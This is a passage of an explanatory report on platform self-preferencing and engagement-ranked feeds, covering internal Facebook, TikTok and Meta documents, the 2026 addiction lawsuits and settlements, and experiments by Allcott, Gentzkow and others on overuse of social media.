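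Economists disagree about what the theory implies overall. Dendorfer and Seibel write that it generally finds self-preferencing harmful to consumers, but Etro lists some of the papers they cite as suggesting that harm is rare. They may differ partly because Etro's conclusion also covers a marketplace's decision to sell its own products at all, which can help shoppers even if steering does not. Etro has disclosed consulting for Amazon, which is a reason to check his assumptions. The most important are that outside sellers compete hard and that fees can capture the profit.

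### Why a ban can raise prices

Some proposals would ban platforms from selling on their own marketplaces. *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) shows that such a ban can harm consumers even if the platform would otherwise copy other sellers' products and favour its own.

One possible reason is that the platform's product competes with strong sellers. Suppose an outside seller has a kettle worth $50 to shoppers, the platform sells one worth $45 for $30, and small sellers offer one worth $40 for $30. The platform's kettle leaves a shopper $15 better off, so the outside seller can charge no more than $35. Without it, the next-best deal leaves a shopper only $10 better off, and the outside seller can charge up to $40. The lower price depends on shoppers seeing both the platform's kettle and the outside seller's. A platform has an extra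 reason to hide the better kettle if shoppers might find it there and then buy it from the seller's own website, where the platform earns no commission.

In one model that Kittaka and colleagues describe, a platform that starts selling its own goods raises its commission, which pushes up other sellers' prices and drives some of them out. In Etro's more general version, the platform may instead cut its commission if shoppers are more sensitive to the prices of other sellers' goods than to the prices of its own, because lower prices on other sellers' goods attract more visitors without taking many of the platform's own sales. A ban would then remove the reason for the lower commission.

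A ban that covers only favouritism can have a similar side effect. *Regulating Platform Bias* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treats self-preferencing and transaction fees as substitutes, so a platform that loses one may use the other more. Suppose a platform steers 30 of every 100 shoppers to a product worth $3 less to them, a total loss of $90. If a ban ends the steering but higher fees raise the price by $1 for each of the 100, shoppers lose $100 instead. If the price rose by only 50 cents, the ban would leave them $40 better off.

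*Retailer-led marketplaces* models a retailer that both sets fees and steers shoppers, and finds that regulating fees is the policy with the most potential to raise welfare. Decarolis and Li (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, which uses an antitrust case against Google to show that remedies aimed at only one side of the market can reduce welfare.

### What holds bias back

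A platform that gives bad advice risks its reputation only if customers can tell the advice is bad. The customer in the first example who receives 7 instead of 10 never saw the better product. If the next shop would have given them 5, they are right to be satisfied and will probably return. Neither a satisfaction survey nor a count of return visits would reveal the loss of 3.

Hagiu and Jullien prove that an intermediary cannot credibly promise directions better than chance if people cannot observe how accurate the directions are. Suppose people come because they expect the directions to be right nine times out of ten. Their decision to come does not depend on the actual accuracy, so the intermediary earns more by lowering it, and people who foresee this will not believe the promise. The intermediary would be better off if it could prove its accuracy, since more people would come. Repeat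 customers might learn from experience, a possibility that Hagiu and Jullien left for later work.

Competition between platforms helps shoppers in some markets. If the same stores are available everywhere and each shopper uses only one platform, platforms have to compete for shoppers, and Hagiu and Jullien expect them to direct shoppers accurately. If shoppers use several platforms but each store joins only one, platforms compete for stores instead, and may direct shoppers even less accurately than a monopoly would. Competition can also change why platforms sell their own goods. *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) finds that competing platforms do so mainly to attract buyers, not to displace outside sellers. But shoppers can switch to a less biased platform only after they notice the difference.

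A platform can misdirect fewer people when customers check its recommendations for themselves, but most people have little reason to check advice that is usually good. Suppose eight recommendations in ten leave a customer $5 better off and two leave them $10 worse off. Following all ten leaves the customer $20 better off, so a sensible customer who cannot tell which two are bad will follow them all. De Cornière and Taylor make the same point about Google, which has its own services to favour in only a minority of searches.

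Products are especially hard to check when people discover their quality only by using them. Peitz and Sobolev (2025) show in *Inflated Recommendations* that even a company with one such product and no rivals may recommend it to customers who would be better off without it. When there are rivals, the platform also decides how easy they are to find. The box that suggests a similar item never appeared on the Amazon Basics pages that Dendorfer and Seibel collected from Amazon's Canadian site.

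## What company documents and court cases show

A company's feed may harm its users because the company measured the wrong thing by mistake, or because it noticed the harm and chose to keep the revenue. The models don't distinguish between these explanations, but internal records can help, because they show what staff measured and how managers responded. Most of the records now public come from whistleblowers and from lawyers suing the companies, who had strong reason to pick the most damaging pages.

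### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking, rather than videos and articles that people passively watched or read. He said this would be better for users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, later copied thousands of internal pages and gave them to regulators and to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its findings in September 2021. The pages showed that the change also had another motive, as people had been posting and commenting less and staff worried that they would eventually leave.

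The new ranking objective, known inside the company as MSI, gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, according to the Journal. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. Before this adjustment, a 2% chance of a substantial comment added three times as much to a post's score as a 20% chance of a like.

Facebook's ranking system gave a furious comment the same points as a kind one. In internal memos, the company's data scientists warned that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshared material. They also warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread further. One party in Poland told Facebook that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. That was the party's own estimate, and parties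 have other reasons to post negative content.

The Washington Post, working from the same papers, reported that Facebook at first gave the angry-face emoji five times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry faces were especially likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, and in September 2020 Facebook cut the weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, with no measurable drop in engagement. The angry face therefore looks like a bad proxy, but Facebook took about three years to remove its weight.

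Facebook's ranking also boosted posts that were predicted to set off long chains of resharing, and staff found that removing this boost reduced misinformation. Facebook removed it for posts about health and civic matters. In 2020 staff proposed going further, but a manager's notes record that Zuckerberg would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, Facebook's measure of engagement. By then Facebook knew about the harm and had a remedy that worked, so it was deciding how much engagement to give up.

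### TikTok's time limits

In October 2024 more than a dozen US attorneys general sued TikTok. Kentucky had blacked out parts of its complaint so poorly that reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read them by copying and pasting the text, and NPR published the contents.

According to the complaint, TikTok's own research put the threshold for forming a habit at 260 videos. Kentucky's lawyers added that, because a video can be as short as eight seconds, an average user could become addicted in under 35 minutes. That assumes every video lasts only eight seconds (260 × 8 seconds is 34 minutes and 40 seconds). At an average of 20 seconds, 260 videos would take about 87 minutes. The lawyers also chose the word "addicted", whereas TikTok's figure was for forming a habit, and many habits are harmless.

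TikTok released a tool that prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day, although company records show that average use in its tests fell only from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. One of the company's measures of the tool's success was whether media coverage improved public trust in TikTok, and a project manager wrote in a chat, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. Even if more context changed the meaning of the chat message, the test result would be the same.

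The same complaint quotes a TikTok document that linked compulsive use to anxiety, poorer memory and lost sleep. The document shows that staff thought the problem was serious, but it described a correlation, so it doesn't show that the app caused these harms.

### What Meta knew about teenagers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had to hand over internal research in several lawsuits. The judgment in New Mexico's case quotes many of the exhibits (First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

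"Teen Fundamentals", a presentation from May 2020, combined neuroscience with nearly 80 of the company's studies. It described approval as a huge reward for teenagers and noted that the parts of the brain responsible for judgement and foresight mature late, which leaves teenagers "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward. One graphic had arrows running from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. Several witnesses testified about an internal report from 2018 that classed autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like".

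In an August 2022 presentation on late-night use, Meta's researchers reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% were on the app at hours when most people need to sleep. In another presentation, from June 2023, they wrote that engagement terms had an especially large influence on how teenagers' feeds were ranked. The company therefore knew that many teenagers struggled to control their use and that it was ranking their feeds largely by engagement. The percentages don't show how many of those teenagers would have slept better with a different ranking or without Instagram.

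Engagement ranking also helped some adults find children. In June 2019 Meta's staff tested what Instagram recommended to accounts they classed as groomers, and found that 26% of the people it suggested were teenagers. The exhibit would be more informative if it included the same figure for ordinary adults. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the New Mexico jury that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, and that if someone's interest is little girls, it will connect them with little girls.

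In Los Angeles, a lawyer for the plaintiff showed Zuckerberg a list of milestones for Instagram's average daily use, which rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that Meta no longer gave its teams targets for time spent and tried to make its apps useful instead. Béjar told a federal jury in Oakland that Meta earns nothing from people who put the product down, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

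Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who described the common ranking pipeline, testified as an expert in New Mexico. He said that Meta could ask users more often what they value, rely less on signals from impulsive behaviour and measure value over the long run. He had found that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments. Such experiments would miss users who eventually leave because the feed is too hard to put down.

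Quotations from internal research can also mislead. According to one slide that the Journal published in 2021, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. The figure was also based on the girls' own opinions about what had made them feel worse, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with girls who had stopped using the app.

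### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known in court papers as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps' design had hooked her and contributed to her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. Thousands of other people have made similar claims, and the court tried hers early as a bellwether case, to see how a jury would respond. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

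On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, which owes $4.2 million, and 30% to YouTube, which owes $1.8 million.

Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from her home life and had begun before she used Instagram. YouTube's lawyers said the platform was a streaming service, more like television than social media, and that she had not used it heavily. Under California law, a plaintiff can win if negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm, even if there were other causes. The jurors had to decide whether the apps' design had, more likely than not, made a more than trivial contribution to one woman's distress. Their verdict is compatible with Instagram being harmless or even good for most teenagers.

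Meta and Google asked the judge to throw out the verdict, and in June she refused (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed the following month (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

### Design, content and Section 230

The companies' main legal defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else posted. The companies argue that endless scrolling can harm users only through the posts it shows them, and that choosing and arranging other people's posts is publishing. The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over the companies' own product design, much as they might sue a carmaker over the design of a car.

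A federal appeals court accepted a version of this reply in Lemmon v. Snap (2021). Three young men had died in a crash at over 110 miles an hour after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court let two of the families sue because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product did not depend on what anyone had posted. The Los Angeles judge similarly let the jury consider the apps' features but told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content that K.G.M. had seen.

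Design is easier to separate from content in some features than in others. Autoplay and late-night notifications work in much the same way whatever the videos show. A ranking algorithm is harder to separate because all it does is choose which posts people see. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, moreishness is a property of the content, so a feed that maximises engagement does its harm by selecting moreish items.

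Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge handling many similar suits, assessed the features one by one in November 2023. She held that Section 230 shielded companies from liability for endless feeds and for using algorithms to promote engagement, but not for failing to offer effective parental controls or tools that let users limit their own time.

The companies also rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as expression, but it did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to what users do. Soon afterwards, a federal appeals court applied that decision against TikTok in Anderson v. TikTok, a case brought by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge". The court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were its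 own speech, Section 230 did not cover them, because it protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. A company that argues its rankings are expression may therefore strengthen its First Amendment defence but weaken its defence under Section 230.

### What New Mexico's courts ordered

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In the first of the case's two phases, a jury found that Meta had misled people in breach of the state's Unfair Practices Act. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who would not have used Meta's platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. The jury settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, so the $375 million total reflects the number of young people misled rather than the harm Meta's feeds did them.

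In the second phase, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered, without a jury, whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). On 6 August 2026 he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, in addition to the jury's penalty. He also ordered warnings on the platforms, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18.

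Ninety hours a month is about three hours a day, so the limit would affect only the heaviest users. It would apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing it.

The judge did not order Meta to change how it ranks content. Paragraph 173 of the order, as quoted by the blogger rawveg (2026) in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, grants no relief concerning "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". The judge also refused the state's request to make Meta remove infinite scroll and autoplay. In a passage reproduced by Hendrix (2026) in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, he wrote that changes to features used across the industry "require legislative or executive branch action". He reasoned that ordering only one company to make them could unreasonably damage its competitive position, and might conflict with the First Amendment and Section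 230 because those features directly affect how content is presented.

The judge had nonetheless rejected Section 230 as a defence to the nuisance claim itself, reasoning that the state was challenging design and not other people's posts. The two rulings are consistent if a court may make a company pay for the consequences of its design without ordering a new one. But a single payment for past harm gives Meta little reason to change its ranking unless it expects similar judgments. KANW (2026) reported that Torrez welcomed the ruling but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do to protect children online. Legislators can go further than the judge thought he could, and California and the European Union have acted on feed design directly.

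Meta has said it will appeal. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business's *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* said the company remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers and would keep defending itself against claims that "misrepresent the facts".

### The dispute over causes

The judge went further than the Los Angeles jury by making a finding about a whole population, that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of a mental health crisis among New Mexico's teenagers. Critics of the lawsuits think the science cannot support such a claim. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in Nature in 2024 that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects of social media on young people and had mostly found no effects, or small or mixed ones.

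Much of the New Mexico evidence was correlational. In a 2023 state survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide. Heavy use may cause some of the difference, but depressed teenagers may also turn to their phones more, and troubles at home may cause both depression and heavy use.

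Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, tried to isolate the effect of social media on mental health by adjusting for the other factors in the survey and drawing on published studies. He estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17, or 21% of those with any mental health concern, had a concern that they would not have had without social media. These figures imply that nearly half of the age group had at least one concern, so the category must include many milder problems. The adjustment could account only for factors that the survey measured. The estimate also covers all social media, not just Meta's apps, and does not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

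Other companies reach more teenagers. The First Judicial District Court cited a 2024 Pew Research Center survey that found 73% of US teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok, 50% used Instagram and 20% used Facebook. The judge accepted that the other companies shared the blame, and that social media helps people keep in touch and gives marginalised people a community they may lack offline. He gave weight to clinicians and school staff who had seen the harm at first hand and singled out Instagram, though psychiatrists mostly see teenagers who are struggling.

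Meta submitted as evidence a report on adolescent health by the US National Academies, a body that advises the government on science. The report lists gun violence, climate change, poverty and isolation among the proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health. It concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. The judge cited the report for the alternative causes and the benefits of social media, but he was more persuaded by the state's experts. One of them, the psychologist Jean Twenge, testified that most studies following teenagers over time found that social media use led to depression, and that in experiments, people who cut down on it became less lonely and less depressed.

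Meta also ran its own experiment, a 2020 study with the survey company Nielsen called Project Mercury. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, it found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project, and a spokesman later said that its method was flawed because participants already believed Facebook was bad for them. That objection is fair, since participants knew they had stopped using Facebook and their expectations could have affected the results. But the study is better evidence of cause than anything in the state survey, and Meta could have designed a better one if it wanted to know the answer. Even a flawless version would have measured the effect of quitting Facebook altogether, without showing how much of that effect came from the ranking.

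The critics' objection is therefore stronger against the claim of a statewide crisis than against the documents. An internal memo can prove that managers were warned and chose not to act, which matters for claims of negligence and deception whatever the average effect on teenagers. Memos cannot establish that average effect, because their writers usually had no comparison group, and verdicts cannot establish it either.

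### The settlement with the states

A larger case was already under way in Oakland, where a jury trial of several states' claims against Meta began on 18 August 2026. The states accused the company of designing features that addict children, hiding the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent. Meta settled on 26 August, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The deal covers claims by 47 states.

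New Jersey's attorney general announced that Meta would pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, while Meta put the total at about $18 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reported that the states will receive the money over ten years. A total of $17 billion would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

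The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. Meta agreed to a firm two-hour daily limit for teenagers, with pauses during use. It will also block access from midnight to 6am, stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays and limit the display of "like" counts. Most of these terms will last at least a decade, according to News From The States. If Meta's 2020 graphic is right, fewer notifications should lead to fewer sessions and less time spent. The firm limit should also reduce use more than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, as long as teenagers cannot get round it by giving a false age. Meta has promised stronger age checks.

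The settlement also requires content controls, but none of the main terms the Associated Press listed replaces engagement as the ranking objective. Meta can still fill a teenager's two hours with whatever best holds their attention. In the two-selves model, a time limit caps how much a user can lose by staying too long but doesn't improve the items they see before reaching it.

Meta will pay about 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube also accept age checks, night-time restrictions and a limit of one hour a day for young users. If they do, Meta will tighten its own limit too. A platform that restricts teenagers' use on its own may lose them to rivals, so Meta has a reason to pay for a rule that also binds its competitors. The arrangement also gives the states a financial reason to press TikTok and YouTube to agree.

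The settlement did not end the suits by individuals and school districts. In late October 2026 Meta settled with the plaintiffs in another addiction case, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026). Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that the court was already choosing a jury for what would have been the second bellwether trial in Los Angeles, and that the deal left Snap as the only defendant. Each settlement spares Meta a possible verdict and leaves the legal questions open. The appeal in the K.G.M. case and the one Meta has promised in New Mexico could lead to rulings on whether Section 230 protects the design of a feed.

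## Surveys and experiments on whether people use feeds more than they want to

Estimates of problematic use, such as the 18.3% that Meta reported for teenagers on Instagram, depend on which questions researchers ask and how high a score they require to count use as problematic. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by observing what people do when they are paid to use an app less or given a way to lock themselves out of it.

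### What addiction scales measure

Psychologists usually measure social media addiction with short questionnaires. Many draw on six components of addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more and more of it), mood modification, withdrawal, relapse, and conflict with work or other people.

The widely used Bergen scale has one question for each component. People answer from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals run from 6 to 30. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* uses a version adapted to Instagram and counts a total of 24 or more as addictive behaviour. Reaching 24 requires an average answer of 4.

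*Scrolling through adolescence* scores teenagers differently, using six yes-or-no questions to sort them into three groups, with four or more yeses counting as "high". The cut-offs divide the sample roughly into thirds, so the "high" group will be fairly large however mild the teenagers' problems are.

Estimates of social media addiction rates therefore vary widely. *Social media addiction*, a study of its links with personality and mental distress, cites a meta-analysis by Cheng and colleagues in which the estimates ran from 0 to 82%. The average was 5%, 13% or 25%, depending on how strict the classification was.

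A high score on a scale is not enough for a clinical diagnosis. *Searching for Social Media Addiction* points out that the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires significant distress or impairment for every addictive disorder. DSM-5 recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, but neither DSM-5 nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 lists social media addiction, so researchers have no official criteria to check their scales against.

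Esther Rincón, a psychologist at San Pablo CEU University in Madrid, described very serious cases among children and adolescents, including failure at school, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025). She said that patients rarely come in saying they are addicted to Instagram, and that they usually have another condition, such as anxiety, depression or a substance addiction, with the compulsive use emerging alongside it.

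### Feeling addicted and having symptoms

Many people call themselves addicted to Instagram without showing the symptoms. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American users for a paper in Scientific Reports, which Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025) summarises. Of these users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. That 2% is about eight people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that the share who are actually addicted is probably even smaller, because a professional would be unlikely to diagnose everyone in the at-risk group.

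Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage explains part of the gap. In three years of American news, they counted 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". They then tested the label's effect on another 824 users. Those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more. The label may therefore make it harder for people to cut down, although the experiment measured feelings, not later use.

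The finding about labels is stronger than the claim that users "overestimate" their addiction. In everyday speech, people who say they are addicted to Instagram may only mean that they use it more than they intend to, and a low score on a clinical scale wouldn't disprove that. The participants were also 44 years old on average, and Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that researchers should repeat the study with people aged 12 to 30, who use Instagram most.

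Critics of the recent jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube have used this research to argue that the lawsuits rest on a false premise. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious harm, but not for the vast majority. But Nesi argues that keeping the word for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding companies accountable, because using it more loosely shifts attention from platform design to individual diagnosis.

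People can also lose time and sleep to a feed without it making them ill. In a 2020 survey of about 1,900 American adults, more than half thought they used their phones too much. About 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth, while 42% wanted no change. About 41% often or always experienced at least one sign of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep. That is about 20 times Anderson and Wood's 2%, mainly because one frequent symptom was enough to count.

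### Paying people to use their phones less

The survey was part of an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), reported in *Digital Addiction*. They define addiction as self-control problems combined with habit formation, in which using something now makes a person want more of it later. This definition does not refer to illness.

The economists recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phones or social media. Each participant installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The economists counted time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as "social media" use, so their results include time spent reading the news in a browser but exclude time spent in the TikTok app.

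To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants money to cut down for three weeks. The payment was $50 for each hour by which someone reduced their average daily use, up to $150, or $2.50 for every hour not spent on the apps. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

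The experiment also tested Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction. Participants learned of the payments three weeks before the payments began. Someone who plans ahead would start cutting down at once, because a weaker habit makes it easier to earn the money later. The economists calculated that people who planned ahead fully would have used the apps for about 16 minutes a day less before the payments started. The actual drop was about 2 minutes, which could have been chance. Yet participants predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they understood the habit but did not act on it.

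The wording of the reminders may explain part of this result. Participants received text reminders that read, "There is no bonus for changing your screen time before then." This was true and avoided confusion about dates, but it may have discouraged some of them from starting early.

### Letting people set their own limits

To measure self-control problems, the economists gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so nobody could raise the limit itself on impulse. When time ran out, the tool closed the app. Some participants could then get more time immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest could not get more time at all.

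Limits were optional, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them in place into the final weeks. On average, the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which is evidence against Becker and Murphy's model of people as consistent planners.

TikTok's 60-minute prompt reduced teenagers' use by only about 1.4%. The two figures cover different apps and age groups, and the tools also differed. The economists helped people choose limits that matched their own idea of a good amount of use, and they expect the tool would have had less effect without this help. People can instantly override most limits built into phones. In *Digital addiction*, a policy paper on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) suggest that even a short delay could help, since people feel less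 temptation when deciding whether to scroll in a few minutes than when deciding whether to scroll now.

The limits would not help people who don't realise they need them. Participants without the tool underestimated their future use in every survey, by about 4% on average, even though the economists had just reminded them of their recent use.

### How the economists reached 31%

The economists estimated from both parts of the experiment that people would use these apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems.

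They first estimated how strongly past use affects present use. In their model, each person has a stock of habit that changes from one three-week period to the next:

next stock = ρ × (present stock + present use)

Here ρ is the fraction that carries over. Each extra unit of stock adds *k* units to use. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes while they lasted and by 19 and then 12 minutes in the two periods afterwards, so

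19 = *k* × ρ × 56

12 = *k* × (ρ × 19 + ρ² × 56)

Solving the two equations gives a ρ of about 0.3 and a *k* of about 1.15. If someone permanently cuts their use by one minute a day, their stock eventually falls by ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.43. Multiplying that by *k* gives a further drop in use of about 0.49 minutes.

Next, the economists assumed that the time limits removed all temptation. The limits had reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. Lower use weakens the habit, which reduces use by another 0.49 × 24.3 minutes, or about 12, and that drop weakens the habit further. The total reduction is 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of the 153 minutes a day that participants started at.

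About half of the 31% therefore comes from an observed change in behaviour, and the other half from the model's prediction of what would happen as habits faded. The experiment does not fully support that prediction, because the model implies that the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people may have lost some motivation or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. On the other hand, the limits probably left some temptation in place, and most of the alternative assumptions they tried produced a larger estimate. The observed 16% drop does not depend on the model's assumptions about habit.

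Participants differ widely from the average. The economists estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A strict limit for everyone would inconvenience the first group to help the second.

The estimates also support part of the sceptics' case, because people can overuse a platform and still benefit greatly from it. The economists put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of a single platform's annual value to Americans range from $50 billion to over $300 billion, according to Allcott and colleagues. Those estimates are based on the payment people would accept to give up a platform, and they depend heavily on the assumption that everyone else keeps using it.

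The experiment took place in the first months of the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most platforms. It included only adults, with an average age of 34, and the results were similar for those under 30.

### What happens when people leave a platform

Most research on social media and mental health relies on correlations. A study that follows people for years can show that compulsive use came before their symptoms, but it can't rule out that something else caused both. Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by paying randomly chosen people to deactivate their accounts.

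In an early experiment, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*) had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks. An index of their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

In a much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for the first week only. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks.

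Meta objected that participants' expectations could explain Project Mercury's result. The design of the 2020 experiment partly addresses this objection because both groups had deactivated their accounts, so both had some reason to expect an effect. Expectations could still have influenced the answers.

The longer break from Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to between the 52nd and the 53rd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one meta-analysis improved emotional state by 0.27, and a different index of young people's emotional state fell by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022. The improvement seemed largest among Facebook users over 35 and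 among women under 25 on Instagram, but the researchers had not planned those comparisons, so the age pattern needs confirmation.

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) concluded that the study had found little evidence that social media hurts its users. It noted that eight of the 27 authors worked at Meta, although the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. The effects are small, but people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other smartphone apps, and those who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore compared Instagram mainly with other apps, and can't show how people would feel if they spent that time with friends or asleep. It also can't show the effects of years of use, because the two groups' time off the platforms differed by only five weeks.

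Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data with the standard methods of correlational research, as if they had not run an experiment. The results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, so readers of correlational studies can't correct for the bias by assuming that the true effect is always smaller than the reported one.

### Paying for everyone to leave

In these experiments, one person leaves while their friends stay. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students what they would want if everyone left together.

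The students first stated how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then stated how much they would need if the researchers were also asking all the other participating students at their university to deactivate in return for payment. Finally, they stated how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have every participating student's account deactivated, including their own. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would draw a random offer for whoever was selected. The student would get the offer only if it was higher than the price they had stated, so overstating the price could only lose them a deal they wanted.

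The final sample included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, who gave these average answers:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The usual way of measuring a product's value uses only the first row, which compares using TikTok with leaving it while everyone else stays. It would value TikTok at $55 a month for the average user. But for that user, staying is also $24 a month worse than having nobody on campus use TikTok, so leaving alone is $79 worse. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53.

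Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it did not exist. Among users who wanted to switch off a platform for everyone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they kept using it mainly because they feared missing out (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*).

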